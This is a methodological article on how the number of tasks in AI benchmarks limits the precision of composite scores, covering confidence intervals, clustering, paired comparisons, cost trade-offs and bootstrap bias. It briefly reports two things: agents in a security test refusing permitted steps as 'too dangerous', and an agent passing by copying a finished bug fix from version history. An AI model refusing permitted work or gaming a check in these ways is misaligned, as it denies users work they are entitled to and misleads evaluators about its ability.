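# Few Deep Tasks or Many Shallow Ones in AI Benchmarks, and the Uncertainty of Composite Scores

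## What a composite score measures and what its confidence interval refers to

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for testing AI systems, with a rule for scoring the results. Most benchmarks produce a single score, usually an average over the whole set, which developers and buyers use to compare systems. This score has a margin of error because it is based on a limited set of measurements. The size of that margin depends on how many separate tasks the benchmark contains and on what a reader wants to conclude from the score.

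Suppose two benchmarks cost the same to run and have 800 items each. One has 8 tasks of 100 items and the other has 80 tasks of 10. The 8-task benchmark gives an evaluator a fairly exact score on every task, and enough time to go through the failures on all eight and work out which kinds of item the system gets wrong. The evaluator cannot tell, though, whether a different eight tasks would have produced a similar average. The 80-task benchmark's average depends much less on which tasks were chosen, because one odd task hardly changes it. But ten items are too few to measure performance on any single task precisely, and few teams will study eighty tasks closely.

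An *item* is the smallest unit with a score of its own, such as one exam question. A *task* is a group of items that test one thing, or a single long assignment that a grader marks as a whole. The *task battery* is the set of tasks whose scores an evaluator combines into one number, the *composite score*. A *run* is one attempt by a system at an item or task. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same system can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next.

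Sources use these terms differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses "test item" for an item and "trial" for a run. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a task is a single test. This fits the testing of agents, which are systems that work through a series of steps with tools such as a web browser. A task in an agent benchmark is often one item, such as fixing a bug or changing a flight booking. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 40 computer-security challenges and ten runs at each. The test yields 400 scored runs, but the battery has only 40 tasks.

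Such small batteries are common. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) lists the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. The largest has 307 tasks, but five of the nine have 65 or fewer, and the smallest has 33. Older question-and-answer benchmarks look far bigger, but their item counts can overstate their size. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, according to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024).

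### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 items correctly. Its score is 70%, but another 100 items of the same kind might have given 66% or 73%. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of the score over many such repetitions, which is about 4.6 percentage points here. Miller gives the usual formula for a 95% *confidence interval*, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In this example, the interval is 61% to 79%.

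The 95% describes the method, not this particular interval. If someone repeated the whole exercise a thousand times and computed an interval each time, about 950 of the intervals should contain the system's true success rate. The share that actually contain it is the method's *coverage*. If a method labeled 95% has only 85% coverage, its intervals are too narrow, and readers who trust the label will see differences between systems where there may be none.

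The standard error of a composite score depends on what counts as repeating the benchmark. If the evaluator runs the same system on the same items again, only the system's own randomness changes the score. If the evaluator writes new items for the same tasks, the score also varies with the choice of items. If the evaluator uses an entirely new set of tasks, the score varies with the choice of tasks as well.

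### The fixed battery and the task population

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) as report AI 800-3. The report distinguishes two quantities that evaluators tend to conflate. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to those in it.

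The distinction that Keller and colleagues make for questions also applies to tasks. The *fixed-battery target* is how well a system does on exactly the tasks in the battery. The *task-population target* is how well it would do on the wider range of tasks that the battery represents. Benchmark accuracy is the strictest version of the fixed-battery target, since it holds the questions fixed as well as the tasks. The same average is often the best estimate of both targets, but the confidence interval around it differs between them.

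A simulation in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows how much the two intervals can differ. A simulated agent attempted 20 tasks 20 times each, with a success probability for each task drawn at random between 0 and 1. Its average score was 0.4825, with a standard error of 0.020 counting only the randomness of the runs and 0.073 when the choice of tasks was also counted. Taking 1.96 standard errors to either side gives an interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.52 for the fixed battery and 0.34 to 0.63 for the task population. More runs per task would shrink the first interval towards zero width but would narrow the second only slightly, because they add no new tasks to the sample. Real agents' success rates may not be so evenly spread between 0 and 1, so the ratio between the intervals' widths will vary from case to case.

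The same split appears in results from real models. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's own summary of AI 800-3, includes results for some of the 22 language models tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. According to the summary, the ordinary formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. An evaluator who uses this formula by default is therefore treating a population of questions, rather than of tasks, as the target.

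Two systems can differ clearly on a fixed set of tasks but not on the population of tasks it was drawn from. In an invented example, systems A and B take a battery of eight tasks with 100 items each, and both get around 60% of the items right. A is ahead by 30, 25, 20 and 15 points on four tasks, level on one, and behind by 5, 10 and 15 points on the other three, for an average lead of 7.5 points. If the eight tasks are held fixed, the sampling of items gives that lead a standard error of about 2.4 points. The interval then runs from about 3 to 12 points, so A is clearly better on these eight tasks. For the task population, the standard error depends on the spread of the eight differences and is about 6 points. The interval then runs from about −4 to +19, so another battery could easily have put B ahead. A multiplier suited to only eight tasks would widen this interval further.

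Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark with eight tasks, and recomputed the ranking for every possible set of four tasks. Six different models came first across the 70 sets.

Which target is correct depends on what the score is used to claim. A company that wants to know whether a new version of its agent still handles everything the old one did cares about those tasks. Anthropic describes test suites of this sort, on which the pass rate should stay near 100%. The fixed-battery interval is the right one there, because uncertainty about other tasks is irrelevant. But when a score is presented as evidence that one model is better at programming, the claim extends to tasks outside the battery. As Hardy and colleagues point out, reliability is a property of a particular claim and evaluation design,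 not of a benchmark alone. Their analysis also covers the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and take actions. An interval that allows for the choice of tasks still doesn't account for how the score might change under another scaffold.

### Why the tasks are seldom a random sample

The statistical methods for treating a benchmark's tasks as a sample from a larger population come from survey sampling, where a pollster draws names at random from a list of the population. Benchmark designers rarely have such a list. Miller acknowledges this and asks the reader to suppose that the questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. This assumption allows the formulas to be used, but it doesn't describe how anyone builds a benchmark.

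*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the best figures on how benchmark items are chosen in practice. In it, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used only random sampling. More than half chose at least some items deliberately to cover a field, and 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, taking whatever data was at hand. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, so these percentages are approximate, but no plausible correction would make random sampling the norm. The review covers items rather than whole tasks, which are fewer and more expensive to build, but there is little reason to think that designers pick tasks more randomly.

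How designers choose tasks affects what the average score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that contestants sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles large numbers, however many AIME problems an evaluator added. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, such as those in a bug tracker. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it overrepresents past failures, so the average does not estimate how often the agent succeeds in ordinary use.

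*Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) compares routers, programs that decide which language model should handle a request, on four benchmarks. The tasks are a uniform random sample for two of the benchmarks and the first entries of a filtered list for the other two, so the paper treats every inference as "conditional on the evaluated task IDs", which is the fixed-battery target. Even the random samples support conclusions only about the pools they were drawn from. One consists of 60 of the 36,497 prompts in a published table, so its results can be generalized to that table but not to everything people ask of language models.

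An interval for the task-population target therefore depends on assumptions about how the tasks were sampled. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for a benchmark score to generalize: the test data are independent of the models (no training on the test), they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. It adds that weaker versions of these conditions can also suffice. Adding items to a benchmark helps only with the third condition. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) similarly argues that more items can improve precision within the operation tested without justifying extrapolation to professional work. To support that extrapolation, it recommends sampling outside tasks by a written rule. Milletarì and Kundu likewise call independent task draws "a modeling assumption,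 not a guarantee of benchmark construction".

If the tasks are not a random sample, the confidence interval is best understood as referring to the further tasks that the same designers would have produced by the same process. Hardy and colleagues define their task population this way, and warn that generalizing to new tasks of the benchmark's kind does not show that the benchmark represents all real-world uses. Even for this narrower population, the interval can be too wide or too narrow. It may be too wide if the designers deliberately spread their tasks across a field, since the score can then be closer to the true average than a random sample would get. It may be much too narrow if they took whatever tasks were available or wrote ten variations on one idea.

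The task-population interval is still worth reporting alongside the fixed-battery one, even though it assumes that the tasks were randomly sampled. The fixed-battery interval counts the uncertainty from the choice of tasks as zero, which for any claim about a general ability is a worse guess than the one random sampling would give. The wider task-population interval roughly indicates how much the choice of tasks matters, provided that readers know about the sampling assumption.

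### Per-task analysis and its cost

Even if more tasks give a better estimate of general performance, *per-task analysis* is the main reason to use fewer, apart from the cost of building and running tasks. Per-task analysis is the close study of what a system did on one task. An analyst reads the transcript, which is the full record of the system's messages, its actions and the results it got back, and checks whether the grader marked the outcome correctly. Comparing successful runs with failed ones then helps the analyst find what caused the failures.

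Pass-or-fail scores discard nearly all of this information. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that an agent gets the same score whether it fixed a bug by understanding the code or by finding the finished repair in the project's version history. In the security test with 40 challenges, Dubois and colleagues saw unexpectedly low scores and read the transcripts. In several of them, the agent had declined to carry out key steps, often describing them as "too dangerous". A search for typical refusal phrases found a few cases but missed others, because the models worded their refusals in different ways. The composite score therefore partly measured the agent's willingness to carry out the steps, which nobody could have learned from the score alone.

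Reading transcripts this way is slow. Each run in that test could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so 400 runs could use a billion. Dubois and colleagues call reading every transcript of a large dataset impractical and suggest sampling them. Other language models can do some of the reading, though the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to validate them against human labels. Much of the effort also depends on the number of tasks rather than the number of runs. Someone has to learn what each task demands, what a good solution looks like and where the grader might go wrong. After that, a tenth transcript of the same task takes far less work than a first transcript of a new one. An evaluator with a fixed number of expert hours will therefore learn more from few tasks.

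*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving agents a very small number of long, realistic assignments and studying the results in detail. In the paper's own trial, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The trial cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had approved it. An experiment at Anthropic in which agents wrote a C compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) cost about $20,000. Such experiments are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, and judging the results also requires expert reviewers. Kapoor and colleagues concede that such evaluations "cannot cleanly rank models", since with so few runs the variation between runs can exceed the difference between two agents.

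## How the number of tasks limits precision

An evaluator who picks a few tasks for close study loses some precision in the composite score, which a short formula can quantify. Suppose a battery has M tasks with n items each, and the system attempts every item K times. The composite score is the unweighted average of all the results, and it varies with the choice of tasks and items and with random variation between runs.

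Each of these sources has a variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. Averaging independent quantities divides their variance by their number, and the battery contains M tasks, M × n items and M × n × K runs. If the tasks are a random sample from their population and the items are a random sample within each task, the variance of the composite score is

between-task variance / M + item variance / (M × n) + run variance / (M × n × K).

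The standard error is the square root of this sum. Extra items shrink the second and third terms, and extra runs shrink only the third. The first term depends only on the number of tasks, so the standard error cannot fall below the between-task standard deviation divided by the square root of M, however many items each task has.

The general rule in Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, is to divide each random source of variance by the number of levels of its factor. If a benchmark's categories are a sample from a larger set, the formula gains a term for the variance between categories, divided by the number of categories. Messing treats the categories in the paper's data as fixed, so that term drops out. Likewise, for the two targets from the previous section, the formula includes all three terms for the task-population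 target but omits the first for the fixed-battery target.

### Eight tasks or eighty

Take again the two benchmarks with 800 items each, one with 8 tasks of 100 items and the other with 80 tasks of 10. Suppose a system gets half of all items right, with one run per item, and its true score varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. A pass-or-fail result with an average of 0.5 has a total variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Differences between tasks account for 0.2² = 0.04 of this. The remaining 0.21 is variance within tasks, which combines the item and run terms because we cannot separate them with only one run per item.

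| | 8 tasks of 100 items | 80 tasks of 10 items |
|---|---|---|
| Between-task term | 0.04 / 8 = 0.0050 | 0.04 / 80 = 0.0005 |
| Within-task term | 0.21 / 800 = 0.00026 | 0.21 / 800 = 0.00026 |
| Standard error, task population | 7.3 points | 2.8 points |
| Multiplier for a 95% interval | 2.36 | 1.99 |
| Interval, task population | ±17 points | ±5.5 points |
| Interval, fixed battery | ±3.2 points | ±3.2 points |

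For the fixed battery, the two designs are equally precise because both contain 800 items. For the task population, the 8-task design's interval is three times as wide as the other design's. It runs from 33% to 67%, which is too wide to distinguish a mediocre system from a fairly good one.

The multipliers come from Student's t distribution, which statisticians use when they estimate the standard deviation from the same small sample as the average. The usual 1.96 assumes that the standard deviation is known. If eight task scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the true value could plausibly lie between 13 and 41. With eighty tasks, the range is about 17 to 24. These figures assume that task scores follow a bell curve, and intervals based on that assumption can be unreliable in small samples.

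Even with an unlimited number of items in each task, the 8-task benchmark's interval would narrow only from ±17.2 to ±16.7 points. Adding four tasks of 100 items each would narrow it to ±13.

An evaluator can compute the task-population interval without estimating the three variances separately. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the observed task scores divided by the square root of M, which already reflects all three variances because the observed scores vary with the items and runs as well as with the tasks. The fixed-battery interval depends on the variance within each task, so computing it requires item-level results.

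### How far repeated runs can help

Running each question several times is the easiest way to collect more data, because it requires no new questions. Miller calculates the benefit for a benchmark of independent questions on which the system's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running every question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third, and running it four times cuts the variance by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, which would narrow the confidence interval by 42%.

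The limit on a real benchmark can be much lower. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. They estimate that unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that gained most. The models were more consistent than in Miller's example. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs of a problem about 80% of the time. The test used a low temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, so repetition might help more at the higher temperatures common elsewhere.

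*ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports a figure that looks even smaller, attributing only about 1% of the variance in its results to repetition. But this figure counts only shifts that affect a whole repeat of a benchmark. Random variation in individual answers would fall into the quarter of the variance that the analysis leaves unexplained, so the 1% is not an estimate of the run variance in the formula above.

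Miller and Zhou et al. both treat single questions as the sampled units. When a benchmark groups its items into tasks, repeated runs narrow the task-population interval even less, because they reduce only part of a within-task term that is often small already. In the 8-task example, the ±16.7 points that remain with unlimited items would also remain with unlimited runs.

A few repeated runs still help measure how much of the within-task variance is luck. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, with the rest of the budget going to new problems. Messing tested a similar approach in a simulation with 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The approach used the budget for more questions first and, once those ran out, for different wordings of the prompt. Its error was half that of a standard single-prompt evaluation with the same budget.

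### Clustered standard errors

The most common mistake with grouped items is to count them all as independent. In the example, this gives both benchmarks a standard error of √(0.25/800), or 1.8 points, and an interval of ±3.5. For the task population, the true standard error is four times as large with 8 tasks and 1.6 times as large with 80. A standard correction factor, the *design effect*, gives the same result. It is 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, where n is the number of items per task and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks, here 0.04/0.25 = 0.16. With 100 items per task, the design effect is about 17, so the 800 items are equivalent to 47 independent ones. With 10 items per task, it is 2.4, and the 800 items are equivalent to 328.

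Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*, which estimates this correction directly from the results. A cluster is any group of related items, such as the questions about one passage. For N items in total, the formula is

clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ),

where SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all pairs of different items i and j in the same cluster, with each pair counted twice. If a system tends to do well on all the questions about one passage and badly on all those about another, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products cancel out and the ordinary standard error remains.

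Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On the reading test DROP, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so its 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 unrelated ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. RACE-H has just three or four questions per passage, so related questions have less chance to distort the result.

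All three benchmarks have hundreds of clusters. When tasks are few, even the clustered formula gives intervals that are too narrow. In the example, with eight equal tasks and the usual multiplier of 1.96, it would give about ±13 points instead of ±17.

Clustering is also the wrong correction for some questions. Zhou and colleagues computed an interval that treated all 495 runs of a model as independent. It was about half as wide as it should have been for drawing conclusions about new problems. It was also about twice as wide as necessary for conclusions about the 99 problems in the test, because it counted stable differences in difficulty between problems as random variation.

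### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

Most readers want to know which of two systems is better, and a small battery can measure the difference between them more precisely than it can measure either system alone. A task that is hard for one system is usually hard for the other too. A *paired comparison* subtracts one system's score from the other's on each task and averages the differences, so shared difficulty cancels out. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of M, the number of tasks.

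Suppose the difference between two systems varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 8 points. Ignoring item noise, the interval for the average difference is ±6.7 points with 8 tasks and ±1.8 with 80. If the systems had instead been tested on separate sets of 8 tasks each, with the 20-point spread from before, the interval would be about ±21.

Pairing helps more when the systems are more similar. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), Anthropic's summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of leading models. For agents, Hardy and colleagues estimated how much difficulty varies, using log-odds, the scale on which their statistical model adds the effects of task and AI model. The overall difficulty of tasks within a benchmark had a standard deviation of 2.41, and the variation specific to one model on one task had a standard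 deviation of 0.88. Pairing removes only the variation in overall difficulty, which on this scale cuts the standard error due to the choice of tasks to about a third of its unpaired value.

The spread can be much larger than 8 points, though. In the previous section's example, system A led system B by an average of 7.5 points on eight tasks, and the differences had a standard deviation of 17 points. With the multiplier for eight tasks, the interval for A's lead runs from −7 to +22 points.

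Pairing also makes noise from items and runs a larger share of the remaining variance, because it removes much of the variance between tasks. If the two systems' results on individual items are unrelated apart from the shared difficulty of each task, including item noise widens the intervals from ±6.7 to ±8.6 points with 8 tasks, and from ±1.8 to ±4.9 with 80. The 80-task design is still more precise, but by much less than when each system is scored separately.

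Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same shift in real comparisons between many pairs of models on a range of benchmarks. After pairing, the noise from runs was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. This is compatible with the small benefit of repetition that Zhou and colleagues found, because they studied the scores of single models. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang does not apply the clustering correction, so the gain could be smaller on benchmarks whose questions come in related groups.

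An evaluator can use the same reasoning to decide how many tasks to commission. Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect a given difference, which also applies to tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed is about 7.85 times the variance of the paired differences, divided by the square of the true difference. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 8 points and the true difference is 3 points, the evaluator needs about 56 tasks, again ignoring item noise. No fixed number suits every benchmark. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026), the share of tasks needed to reproduce a full benchmark's verdicts ranged from 15% on one benchmark to 90% on another.

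### When a new task costs more than a new item

So far, the comparison has assumed that 80 tasks of 10 items cost no more than 8 tasks of 100. That may be true of running them, but someone also has to build each task. Suppose each task has a fixed cost, which covers its software environment and its grading rules, and each item adds a smaller cost. The total budget is then

M × (task cost + n × item cost).

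For a given budget, more items per task mean fewer tasks. Using the budget to replace M in the variance formula, and then finding the n that makes the variance smallest, gives

best n = √( (task cost / item cost) × (within-task variance / between-task variance) ).

In the example, the variance ratio is 0.21/0.04 = 5.25. If a new task costs 100 times as much as a new item, the best number of items per task is √525, or about 23. The budget doesn't appear in this formula, so an evaluator with more money should add tasks of the same size instead of enlarging the existing ones.

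At these prices, 8 tasks of 100 items each cost as much as 1,600 items. The same money would pay for 13 tasks of 23 items each, which narrows the task-population interval from ±17 to about ±13 points. The 80-task design would cost more than five times as much as the 8-task one.

The exact number of items per task matters little. For the same budget, the standard error is only about 5% larger with 10 or 50 items per task than with 23, and 18% larger with 100. The formula ignores the larger multiplier that a small battery of tasks needs, which is a reason to choose somewhat fewer items per task and more tasks than it suggests.

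The formula favors deeper tasks in two situations. The first is when analysts study the results closely. The hours they spend learning what a task demands and checking its grader are part of the task's fixed cost. If those hours raise the cost ratio from 100 to 400, the best number of items per task doubles to 46. The second is a paired comparison, in which the variance between tasks is much smaller. If the differences between two systems have an 8-point spread across tasks and the systems' item results are unrelated, a cost ratio of 100 gives about 81 items per task. A battery of fairly few, large tasks is therefore easier to defend for comparing two similar systems than for estimating how good one system is.

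Few published figures show how long benchmark tasks take to write. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 requests that agents must answer by using tools on 36 real servers. Experts spent an average of 4.6 hours writing, checking and documenting each request, or about 4,600 hours in all. The 95% intervals on the pass rates are around ±2.5 points, and those of the top three models overlap. Halving the intervals would take four times as many tasks, which would require about 13,800 more hours of expert work. Several rival benchmarks have fewer than 250 tasks, which the paper attributes to the work of writing tasks and grading programs by hand. One of them has 108 tasks, so a pass rate of 78% on it would have a 95% interval of about ±8 points.

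Each task in MCP-Atlas is a single item, so the choice there is between writing new tasks and repeating old ones. Zhou and colleagues derive the matching formula for the best number of runs per problem:

best number of runs = √( (cost of a problem / cost of a run) × (run variance / between-problem variance) ).

In their data, running each problem more than once becomes worthwhile when adding a new problem takes more resources than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per problem are best when it takes as much as about 88 runs.

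A rough calculation for MCP-Atlas shows how much the best number of runs per task depends on the number of systems tested. The average time per task ranged from 27 seconds for the fastest model to 194 for the slowest, so writing a task took between 85 and 600 times as long as running it once. If time stands in for cost, and the variances resemble those in the LeetCode test, the formula gives 5 to 13 runs per task for an evaluator testing one model. But Bandi and colleagues tested 20 models, so each extra run of a task had to be repeated for all 20. At 100 seconds per run, the best number falls to one or two. When many systems will take a benchmark, more of its budget should therefore go to new tasks.

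### Unequal weights and related tasks

The formula for the composite score gives every task the same weight. If the weights differ but still add up to 1, the between-task term becomes the between-task variance multiplied by the sum of the squared weights. The *effective number of tasks* is 1 divided by that sum. Eight equally weighted tasks have an effective number of 8, but if one task carries half the weight and the other seven share the rest equally, the effective number falls to 3.5.

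Weights often become unequal by accident, when an evaluator averages over all items and some tasks have more items than others. The nine benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analyzed have 1,117 tasks in total. Pooling these into one average would give the two largest benchmarks more than half the weight, and the effective number of benchmarks would be 5.3.

Weighting tasks by their number of items reduces item noise, but it usually gives large tasks too much weight. In the running example, the most precise average would give a 10-item task about 70% of the weight of a 100-item task, whereas weighting by items would give it only 10%. Some evaluators deliberately choose weights to reflect, for instance, how often each kind of work comes up. Such weights are part of what the score is meant to measure, so using them means accepting the loss of precision.

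The effective number of tasks is also lower when tasks are related. Suppose the 80 tasks come in 8 families of 10, such as ten bugs from each of eight software projects, and the system's true scores on two tasks from the same family have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 80 tasks give about as much precision as 15 independent ones. The task-population interval widens from ±5.5 to about ±13 points, most of the way to the width of the 8-task design's interval. An evaluator can allow for this by treating each family as a cluster in Miller's formula, although eight families are few enough to cause the small-sample problem again.

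If all the tasks come from a single source, whatever they have in common raises or lowers all their scores together. The spread between scores doesn't include this shared effect, so the computed interval will be too narrow. MCP-Atlas may have a milder version of this problem. Bandi and colleagues compute their intervals as if the 1,000 tasks were independent, but the tasks share 36 servers, and 155 tasks require the same server. A model that handles that server badly could lose points on all 155.

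Adding tasks to a benchmark does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of grader. Bandi and colleagues had three language models grade every answer, and a given system's pass rate differed by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on the grader.

Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit in rankings of the models that power agents. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models, from 0 to 1. Within any one benchmark, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10, because each benchmark had been run with only two or three scaffolds and some models work better with one scaffold than another. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise projected reliability from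 about 0.44 to 0.75, because a model's advantage on any one benchmark would then count for less. This projection assumes that setting up another benchmark costs nothing extra. If it does, the choice between more benchmarks and more tasks in each depends on their relative costs, as it does for tasks and items.

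## What the bootstrap does when there are few tasks

The intervals in the previous section came from formulas. Many evaluators use the *bootstrap* instead. They redraw the observed data at random many times, recompute the score each time, and use the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. The method works for a median or a ratio as easily as for an average, so it doesn't require a new formula for each kind of score. But an evaluator can only redraw the tasks in the battery, and with five or ten of them the usual version gives intervals that are clearly too narrow.

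### A worked example with five tasks

Suppose a system takes five tasks of 20 items each and gets 7, 10, 12, 15 and 16 items right. Its task scores are 35%, 50%, 60%, 75% and 80%, and its composite score is 60%. The *percentile bootstrap*, the simplest and most common version, has four steps:

1. Draw five tasks at random from the five, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Average the scores of the drawn tasks.
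3. Repeat this many times, often 10,000.
4. Sort the averages and find the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. These are the ends of the 95% interval.

One resample might consist of the scores 50, 80, 80, 35 and 60. The 80% task came up twice and the 75% task not at all. The average is 305/5 = 61%.

Five draws with replacement from five tasks have 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely outcomes, few enough for a computer to go through them all. The resulting bootstrap interval runs from 46% to 74%. The t interval from the previous section is much wider. The five scores have a standard deviation of 18.4 points, which gives a standard error of 8.2 points, and the multiplier for five tasks is 2.78, so the t interval runs from 37% to 83%.

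### Why the percentile interval is too narrow

Hesterberg (2014) analyzes the two causes of this gap in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*. One is *narrowness bias*, which arises because the bootstrap treats the five observed scores as the whole population, and scores lie closer to their own average than to the true one. The usual variance formula corrects for this with a factor of M/(M − 1), where M is the number of tasks, but the bootstrap omits that factor. The other cause is a smaller multiplier. When the resampled averages follow a bell curve, the middle 95% extend only 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is less than the t multiplier.

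The table shows both effects for task scores that follow a bell curve. The row for 8 tasks is calculated from Hesterberg's formulas, and the other rows use his published figures.

| Tasks | Effect of the missing factor | Effect of using 1.96 | Width relative to the t interval | Misses on each side (should be 2.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.706 | 63% | 7.7% |
| 8 | 0.935 | 0.829 | 78% | 5.5% |
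| 10 | 0.949 | 0.866 | 82% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.936 | 91% | 3.6% |
| 80 | 0.994 | 0.985 | 98% | 2.8% |

For the 8-task benchmark in the previous section, the interval would shrink from ±17 points to about ±13. The clustered standard error with a multiplier of 1.96 also gave ±13, because redrawing whole tasks and applying the clustered formula produce the same standard error when all tasks are the same size.

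With very few tasks, a percentile interval has a maximum coverage, wherever the analyst sets the cutoffs. The interval can never extend beyond the lowest and highest task scores, because the average of every resample lies between them. If the population of task scores is symmetric around its average, each task is equally likely to score above or below it. With five tasks, all five fall on the same side with a probability of 2/32, and the interval then misses the true average. Coverage is therefore at most 93.75% for five tasks, 87.5% for four and 75% for three.

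With three tasks, the "95%" interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. One resample in 27 consists of three copies of the lowest-scoring task, and 1/27 is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end. Since the order of the draws doesn't affect the average, three tasks give only 10 distinct resamples. Five tasks give 126, which in the example have only 42 different averages.

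### Skewed task scores

Task scores are often lopsided. Suppose a system scores 0% on four tasks and 60% on the fifth, for an average of 12%. About a third of resamples leave out the fifth task and average zero. The percentile interval runs from 0% to 36%, and the t interval from −21% to 45%.

The lower end of the t interval is impossible, but the upper end of the percentile interval is probably too low. If the system does well on only a few tasks in the population, a sample of five can easily contain a smaller share of them than the population does. Hesterberg shows that a good interval must therefore reach further towards the long tail. The percentile interval makes about a third of the necessary correction, and the t interval makes none.

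Even so, the t interval is more accurate in small samples. Hesterberg compared the two on an exponential population, which has many small values and a few large ones. The t interval did better up to a sample size of 34, because the percentile interval's narrowness outweighed its partial correction for skew. Many people use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones, which Hesterberg calls backward. Neither method is good on such data. The percentile interval needed about 2,400 observations, and the t interval about 4,800, to bring the error rate on each side within 10% of its intended value.

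In the extreme case, a system scores 100% on all five tasks, so every resample also averages 100% and both intervals have zero width. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, proposes adding an imaginary group with one success and one failure before resampling. This keeps the interval from collapsing but pulls it towards 50%.

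### Why more resamples do not help

Papers often state the number of resamples prominently, commonly 10,000. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) correctly notes that this number controls only the random error from drawing resamples instead of listing them all. In the five-task example, the interval from 46% to 74% already uses the complete list. Drawing 10,000 random resamples would give an interval close to it, and drawing a million would give one closer still, but both would be much narrower than the t interval.

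Hesterberg recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use and about 15,000 when accuracy matters. With that many, two people who analyze the same data should get the same interval endpoints.

*RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, computes its leaderboard intervals from 5,000 resamples of 14 tasks. These are 90% confidence intervals, and the two faults together make them about 10% narrower than the t method would. This is harmless for the paper's main use of the intervals, which is to show that two results cannot be told apart, because if an interval that is too narrow includes zero, a wider one would too.

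The number of top-level groups can be smaller still. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of language-model training, drew 10,000 resamples from prompts built on only three or four sentence templates. The paper warns about the small number of templates and reports a second interval that treats the items as the independent units.

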